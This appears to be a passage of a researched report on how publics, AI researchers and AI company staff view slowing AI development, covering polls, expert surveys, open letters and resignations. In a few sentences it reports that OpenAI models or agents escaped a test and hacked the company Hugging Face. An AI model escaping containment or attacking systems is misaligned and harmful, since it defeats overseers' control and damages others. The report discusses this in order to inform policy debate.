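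A country that is hopeful about AI could still support delaying it. In the option-value model, people who expect large benefits from AI should think that waiting gives up more. But they may also think a catastrophe is likely, or that researchers would use the extra time well, and those beliefs could outweigh the loss. Many respondents in Public First's international poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

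Most people in a country can expect AI to reduce jobs without being more concerned than excited about it. In South Korea, 76% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share in Pew's 2026 survey. But only 18% are more concerned than excited, and 61% are equally concerned and excited, according to Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*.

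### Do people in rich countries have more to lose?

People in rich countries might fear AI because it could disrupt their good jobs and comfortable lives. Pew's results on jobs support this. In the median high-income country, 55% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in the median middle-income country. Part of the gap arises because more people are unsure in middle-income countries (34%) than in high-income ones (22%). Excluding those who are unsure, the figures are roughly 71% and 55%, so most of the gap remains.

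In richer countries, a larger share of people tend to expect fewer jobs. The correlation with GDP per person is 0.60, so wealth accounts for about 36% of the variation between countries. General concern about AI is much less closely tied to wealth. Singapore is one of the richest countries, yet only 46% of people there expect fewer jobs, and 77% of those who have heard of AI told Gallup that it would help their country.

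Within the United States, the relationship is reversed, with richer households more optimistic about AI. Frey cites a 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 60% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 thought AI would help them more than it hurt them day to day, compared with 26% in households with incomes below $50,000. This suggests that income alone is a poor measure of what people stand to lose. It is still compatible with the idea that people fear losing what they have, since a rich household may own shares that rise when AI replaces workers.

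Economic growth may matter more than wealth. Frey describes research by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues, who found that people who grew up when the economy was growing faster were less likely to think that one group's gain must be another's loss. Such people might find a disruptive technology less threatening. Many Asian countries fit this pattern, but fast-growing Poland and Ireland are less enthusiastic about AI than Spain and Italy, and Argentina and South Africa are very hopeful about it despite a generation of stagnation.

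### Does AI replace experts or supply them?

Frey's preferred explanation is that AI competes with expensive experts in rich countries but provides expertise that people in poorer countries never had. A patient in Lyon could see a doctor instead of using an AI assistant, while a patient in the Sahel may have only a distant clinic or nothing. AI may also move professional work to poorer countries by helping less experienced workers catch up. An accountant at one of the big firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo, so employers could save a lot by moving the work.

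This explanation fits India and Nigeria well, but it fits Frey's own example of Cairo less well. If it held there, Egyptians should welcome the prospect of better-paid work from abroad, yet Egypt was one of the three countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. People in Bangladesh were also slightly less likely than Americans to expect AI to help their country. Singaporeans are optimistic even though their country has many highly paid professionals. Diego-Rosell suggests that general stress may affect how people in Egypt and Palestine feel about AI, although Gallup's data can't separate that stress from their feelings about AI itself.

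Researchers could test Frey's explanation more directly by comparing people within one country. If he is right, villagers who live hours from a doctor should be more hopeful about medical AI than similar villagers who live next to a clinic.

### Trust, news and what people will admit

People in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Trust could make people optimistic because they expect their government to deal with the dangers. Or people who think their country is doing well may feel good about both AI and the government.

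Even if trust produces optimism, its effect on support for delay is hard to predict. People who trust their government may see no need for a pause because they expect ordinary regulation to work. But they may also be willing to give officials an off switch that others would fear. British attitudes show that people can be wary of AI and still want a public body to have power over it. In ControlAI's poll, 74% supported making the UK's AI Safety Institute a regulator.

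News coverage could explain some of the differences too. Gault notes that Americans have often heard AI company insiders warn that the technology could kill everyone. Many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development, according to Husan Chahal, a researcher Cave interviewed. Frey doubts that fear of doom explains the differences, because AI researchers educated in Asia rate the risk of catastrophe higher than those educated in the West. But the researchers' views are weak evidence against that explanation, since the public in Jakarta may never hear them.

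Hearing more about AI doesn't have a consistent effect on attitudes, perhaps because what people hear matters more than how much. In about half the countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses. In many countries, though, the same group was more optimistic about AI in daily life.

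Sudden changes in opinion are some of the best evidence that news or recent experience affects attitudes. The share of Swedes under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24% to 45% in one year, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Concern among young people also rose in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Sweden's wealth and institutions can't have changed enough in a year to explain this, but news about AI and the job market for young people might have.

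Some respondents may also hide their doubts. China and Vietnam, which had the most hopeful answers in Gallup's study, are one-party states that promote AI, and people there might hesitate to criticize it to a stranger. Fear of speaking freely can't fully explain the optimism, because people in India and Nigeria are also hopeful and can vote their governments out. A tendency to agree with pollsters may also contribute to the differences if it is stronger in some countries than in others.

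A *list experiment* could show how many people hide their views. Researchers give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down its development of AI". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to say so directly. Researchers would then compare that figure with the share of another random group who agree when asked openly.

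## What do AI researchers want?

Researchers who publish on AI are split almost evenly on whether they want it to advance faster or slower. The best evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run four times since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in a leading journal.

### Faster, slower or the same

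*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 edition of a survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 participants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some of them what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that every project would speed up or slow down equally.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses.

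| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| (of which "much slower") | 5% | 9% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

About 675 people answered this question in 2023. The margin of error would be almost four points even for a random sample, so the fall in "faster" could be due to chance. The question also had no option for stopping, so a researcher who wanted a moratorium would probably have chosen "much slower", along with people who only wanted companies to slow down considerably.

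In the newer edition, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was about 18%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concluded from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. One of Hanania's readers replied that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy.

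The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% little more than a year later, but opinion moved much less. Across three wordings of the question, the share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, that small rise was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Frey, drawing on the 2024 edition, remarked in The Korea Times that researchers educated in Asia see more risk than those educated in the West, but didn't say how much more. In earlier editions, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task sooner than those with one from North America. People who expect AI sooner may worry more because they expect less time for safety work. But someone who studied in Beijing may now work in California, so these results are a poor guide to what researchers living in Asia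 want.

### Why a 10% risk doesn't settle the question

A third of researchers preferred faster progress. They were told to assume that everyone would change speed together, so fear of losing a race can't easily explain their preference. Many of them probably expect AI to do a great deal of good. In 2023, 68% of researchers surveyed thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Almost half of that 68% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

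Others may think it is too early to slow down. In late 2024, researchers gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2042, but the question about pace covered only the next five years. A researcher who expects the danger in the 2040s can consistently favor speed until 2030. In 2023, most participants agreed that AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was at least a very important problem, but they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

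That reason has probably weakened since December 2024. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 26% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 21% expected it within two years.

Researchers may also prefer safety research to a slowdown. In the 2024 edition, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, about twice the share who wanted slower progress. Safety research, like the policies that Winter and Bullock favor, doesn't require a delay. A slowdown would also do little about the dangers that worried researchers most. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. People can make convincing deepfakes with existing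 models.

People who give a low estimate of the risk may be assuming that a slowdown will happen. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most people who give a probability don't state such a condition. Another of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI, in which case it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it.

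People inside the companies can't assume that rivals will slow down too, and they give other reasons for carrying on. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and that he would leave if his work didn't directly reduce the danger. That is a reason to stay in his job, and he could still want the whole industry to slow down. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, described a stronger belief among senior people at the labs, that they are the good guys and that stopping would make things worse.

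Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies and puts the risk at about 50%, rejects that argument. He thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and that each could stop on its own. A researcher's estimate of the risk doesn't show whether they think it would help for one company to stop alone.

Some researchers may not have worked out what their beliefs imply. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes academic colleagues who agree that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but seem to go on living as before.

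### Twenty-five interviews about AI that builds AI

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

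Most of them expected AI to automate research gradually. It would first speed up a researcher's coding, then take over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles without people. One professor predicted that humans would then become the bottleneck and that companies would do all they could to remove them.

The interviewees' most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. In 12 interviews, people pointed out that selling such a system would help a company's competitors. In 10, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips serving customers can't also be used for research. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million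 of researchers' salaries.

Others thought secrecy would be too expensive to last. A startup founder argued that the labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. Some interviewees expected the government to intervene, and one imagined an FBI raid.

Almost all of these researchers favored transparency measures, but they were split on *red lines*, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A red line at the automation of AI research would be close to a conditional pause, which is a commitment made in advance to stop if a given condition is met.

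Some interviewees thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem, and the worries raised in the interviews suggest how. Forcing companies to release their best systems would reduce secrecy, but it could also spread the capabilities, since rivals can *distill* a public model by training a cheaper one on its answers. In six interviews, people said that companies would hold systems back to prevent that spread. If a government took control of the systems instead, it could end up with the concentrated power that many interviewees feared. A red line could also give a company about to cross it a reason to hide its results. Transparency has fewer of these drawbacks.

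Academics were more skeptical than lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Its author thinks this caution persists even though AI can now do so much that the subject requires little speculation. Academics and company researchers sometimes work on the subject together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has co-authors from both groups, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

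The 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers hold the same view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. Seven participants had written about self-improving AI or closely related subjects, and another ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. People who have thought hard about a risk are more likely to consider it urgent, whether because they understand it better or because that is why they chose to study it.

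### When researchers and the public get the same questions

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The two groups answered the same questions about AI that can perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
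|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Developers should start using safeguards now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |

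The public was also more willing than researchers to have governments discourage development, though neither discouragement nor a ban had majority support in either group. Researchers rejected the idea of never regulating AI at least as firmly as the public did, but many didn't want regulation yet.

The public and AI researchers both gave 2050 as the median year by which AI with subjective experience would be as likely as not to exist, and their forecasts did not differ significantly overall. The public's greater caution therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting such AI sooner. The two groups differed more on how dangerous it would be, with 59% of the public and 46% of researchers saying it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience.

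These answers are an imperfect guide to views on transformative AI. A system could transform the economy without feeling anything, and researchers were more likely than the public to believe that AI could match people at demanding tasks without subjective experience. If so, a ban on AI that feels would barely limit what AI can do, yet researchers still opposed it. They may dislike bans on research in general, or doubt that anyone could enforce this one.

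Other comparisons show that the public is warier than experts. In a Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Portfolio also describes a forecasting panel in which the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. The median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. So Americans don't seem to want more caution than experts because they expect faster AI progress.

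Self-interest may explain part of the gap. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Asking every author for permission would slow developers down. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may earn more and advance faster if they can skip it, while other people's jobs are under threat. Still, 64% of the practitioners opposed training without consent. The respondents were recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and mostly lived in Europe, so the exact percentages may not hold for practitioners elsewhere.

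### What the wording does to expert answers

Question wording affects experts' answers as well as the public's. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2042. Those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2098, and nobody knows why the dates are 56 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, or at least close to it.

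The answers about extinction were also inconsistent, though less so. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, but 51% gave at least that chance to this happening because people couldn't control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered each version, and the difference is small enough to be chance, but it still suggests that the percentages aren't precise measurements.

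Asking about extinction also draws attention to it. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this to suggest that researchers aren't concerned about it. That goes too far, because researchers who worry mostly about something else may still think there is a real chance of a catastrophe. The open question measures what comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asks researchers directly how likely they think a catastrophe is.

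The preferred pace also varies with wording. In a survey of researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. This could mean researchers have become more cautious since 2024, but the question was about frontier systems instead of AI progress in general, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is almost ten points at best.

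### Who answers, and who builds the models

As in Live Science's reader poll, people's opinions may have affected whether they replied. If researchers who saw at least a 10% risk were twice as likely as others to answer AI Impacts' invitation, the 51% in the sample would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers invited. That is much lower, but it would still be remarkable for a third of a profession to see such a risk.

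Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics the researchers could look up, such as seniority, but they had no way to check the opinions of people who didn't reply. A forum reader of an AI Impacts post complained that other expert surveys often get higher response rates while paying participants far less, and declined to conclude much about AI researchers in general from the results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

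Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not forecast well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI, not in prediction. They cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. But superforecasters' success in predicting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology, so it isn't clear which group to believe.

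Published authors are also increasingly unrepresentative of the people building frontier models. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their staff are probably underrepresented. This matters for questions about delay because those employees can see unreleased systems and would have to carry out any slowdown. Their salaries and shares also depend on the companies' success.

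The views of lab employees who speak publicly, such as the signatories of the July 2026 statement that Nolan reported on, don't reliably show what all lab employees think. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania covered the project. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, and admits that members of safety teams were overrepresented and that most people who agreed to be interviewed had something to say.

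It is also unclear which way a lab salary biases employees. They might play down a danger that could bring regulation, or exaggerate the power of what their company is building. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious for this reason. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees at every frontier company would help, because it would reach people who don't want to appear on camera and let them answer without their employer knowing.

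## What have open letters and AI company employees asked for?

Most of the evidence about what staff at frontier AI companies want comes from open letters, resignations and conversations with reporters, because nobody has anonymously surveyed the staff of all of these companies. The four open letters that have drawn the most attention since 2023 make very different requests, and only the latest comes solely from AI company employees.

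### Four statements

In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement in October 2025, and AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

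| Statement | Request | Of whom | For how long | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs don't act quickly | At least six months | 31,810 people; open to anyone |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | No period given | AI scientists and other notable figures |
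| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | At least 71,390 people; open to anyone |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | No slowdown requested | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

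The totals aren't comparable, because a few thousand people work on frontier models and billions could sign a public petition. The count for a single statement also changes over time. The superintelligence statement's site at one point showed 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, which is probably a later count.

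Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed the extinction statement, which didn't require them to change anything. People from an unusually wide political range signed the superintelligence statement, from the broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The Future of Life Institute also reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither of the two AI executives it highlighted, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, runs any of those companies.

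### Objections to the first three

Critics of the pause letter complained that it fed hype about AI, that it would let other countries catch up, and that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Nine days after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation used in training, although such fixed thresholds soon become outdated.

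It said six months was too short for rivals to catch up, but conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer. Either the pause would end before that coordination was in place, or governments would have to extend it and give rivals more time.

Time reported that other critics argued that talk of an apocalypse distracted from harms AI companies were already causing. The institute replied that it cared about both, and pointed to its support for rules on discrimination and autonomous weapons. That support shows that one organization can work on both problems, but the critics were worried about what the public and politicians would pay attention to.

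The Center for AI Safety intended the extinction statement to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create *common knowledge* of how many experts shared that concern. Common knowledge means that people who share a belief know that others share it too. An engineer who privately fears AI may keep quiet to avoid seeming eccentric, then speak up after seeing Altman's name on the list. The statement could serve these purposes even if a company signed it and carried on as before, which is the obvious objection to it.

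If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest when researchers can study the real system, the prohibition in the superintelligence statement could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to meet the first condition for lifting it. Supporters can answer that researchers still have a lot to learn from weaker systems, and that people shouldn't have to accept a risk to their lives so that developers can find out how large that risk is.

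### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. It says society "may need the option to buy time", but that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore want the US government to support the development of technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not specify the tools or say when anyone should use them.

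The list had 1,134 names on launch day, 28 July. It had 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Thezvi found only one company conspicuously missing, Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

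A copy of the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By that evening, according to figures thezvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and the DeepMind figure appears to count signatories from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business.

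Seventy people had added personal comments by the end of the first day, and their views varied widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, considered pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world might never need.

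Signatories didn't agree on what slowing down means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took it to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety without reducing the pace of research. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the request but thought the ability to pace AI needed a much clearer definition.

Some reporters described a different request from the one the employees made. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opened by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and mentioned the request for tools only in the next paragraph. Washenko (2026) used the headline *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, although the employees had proposed no rules. Stan (2026) was more careful, stating directly in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that this was not a call to stop.

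Some signatories were open to slowing AI development. Clyde wanted a slowdown soon, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need either a slowdown or an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that they didn't want a pause, but that may be true only of the people he talked to.

Several of the best criticisms came from people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anyway. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where outsiders couldn't examine them. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued. Drago still signed because he thought a mechanism invented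 in the middle of a crisis would probably be a bad one. Song made the same argument, and added that building the tools is a separate decision from using them.

A more awkward criticism is that the signatories asked Washington to act when some of them decide how fast their own companies move. They answer that no company can realistically slow down alone, but Geoffrey Irving considers this exaggerated. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

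### What a signature shows

Thezvi thinks so many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* because of its wording. The letter separates preparing to slow AI from slowing it, avoids the word "pause" and leaves out the full extent of the danger. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees wanted a slowdown now and another 250 only wanted the option, a letter asking for the option could collect 300 signatures. Readers couldn't tell from the list which 50 wanted a slowdown now.

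The superintelligence statement demands a prohibition and still has many times more signatures than the more vaguely worded statements. Vague wording seems to matter most to people who run companies. Amodei, for example, signed the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier* but not the 2023 pause letter, which asked labs for a halt.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. About 96% of the staff at the three largest employers on the list hadn't signed by the first evening. Some presumably disagreed, while others may not have seen the statement or may have been afraid to sign. Signing was probably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was on the list, and some employees there may have felt they ought to sign. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous.

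Public petitions can also include false names. The pause letter leaked before its launch, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The Future of Life Institute tightened its checks, but vouched only for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that some genuine signatories didn't fully agree with the letter.

Some signatures are more informative than others because the signers have inside knowledge. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI does more of his team's work every month and has greatly sped up the team's progress. Few outsiders could know this. But recruiters, salespeople and a content producer also signed, and they may know little more about unreleased models than people who follow the news closely.

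Most employees also have a financial stake in their companies. A slowdown might reduce the value of their shares, which makes their support for it more credible. But new rules could also benefit their employers, because established companies can often cope with them more easily than start-ups can. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who described his endorsement as conflicted, firmly opposed *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests.

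### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had signed in July, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also claimed that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

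Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilization. He thought people at Anthropic understood this well but were caught in a race to get there first, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarized him as arguing that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. He did not claim that either company's safety work was fake.

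Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that it would have to later. He had worked there for only four months, and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

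His post had more than 115 million views within a day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million a day later. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million *people*. That is probably too high, because one person can view a post several times. Fortune's AI reporter complained that warnings like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

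Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*. He took the criticism to be about the whole industry, although Coxon had named Anthropic, and called Anthropic a "most responsible player".

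### What staff say in private

The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of AI companies that week. In a group chat at Anthropic, one person wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Nine of the dozen described meetings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many people at those meetings agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly. Six said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

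That is a stronger request than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, though some people who signed that letter have also publicly asked for more than it did. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". She may have changed her mind since July, or she may have wanted a slowdown all along and signed the most ambitious text available. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She also encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage.

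By November the private debate had moved on to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

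Anonymity lets employees say things that could get them fired, but it also prevents readers from judging how typical those employees are. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16,000 employees, by the same LinkedIn count. The two articles show that some staff want a halt and that the subject is being discussed inside the companies, but not what share of the staff agrees.

Some of the people Mills describes would keep the most powerful models inside the companies instead of releasing them. That would delay public access to new AI but not necessarily its development, because the companies could still use the models to build more capable ones. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

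## Do AI company leaders act on their calls to slow down?

Some employees wanted their chief executives to pause, and in the second half of 2026 the executives slowed down a little. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, and Anthropic postponed one training run. Both companies kept improving and selling AI, and their leaders want standards that would also apply to their competitors.

### Why Amodei called for a slower pace

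Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compared learning about alignment (making AI behave as people intend) from that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As recently as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because he expected authoritarian countries to carry on.

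Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Amodei would use an extra year or two to study how current models go wrong and to improve their alignment. He thinks the public also needs the time to debate how society should use AI. His plan has three steps:

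1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, with offices, badges and laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes it. The evaluators examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

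Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. Evaluators could tell the public how fast the company was going, but their presence alone wouldn't slow it down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

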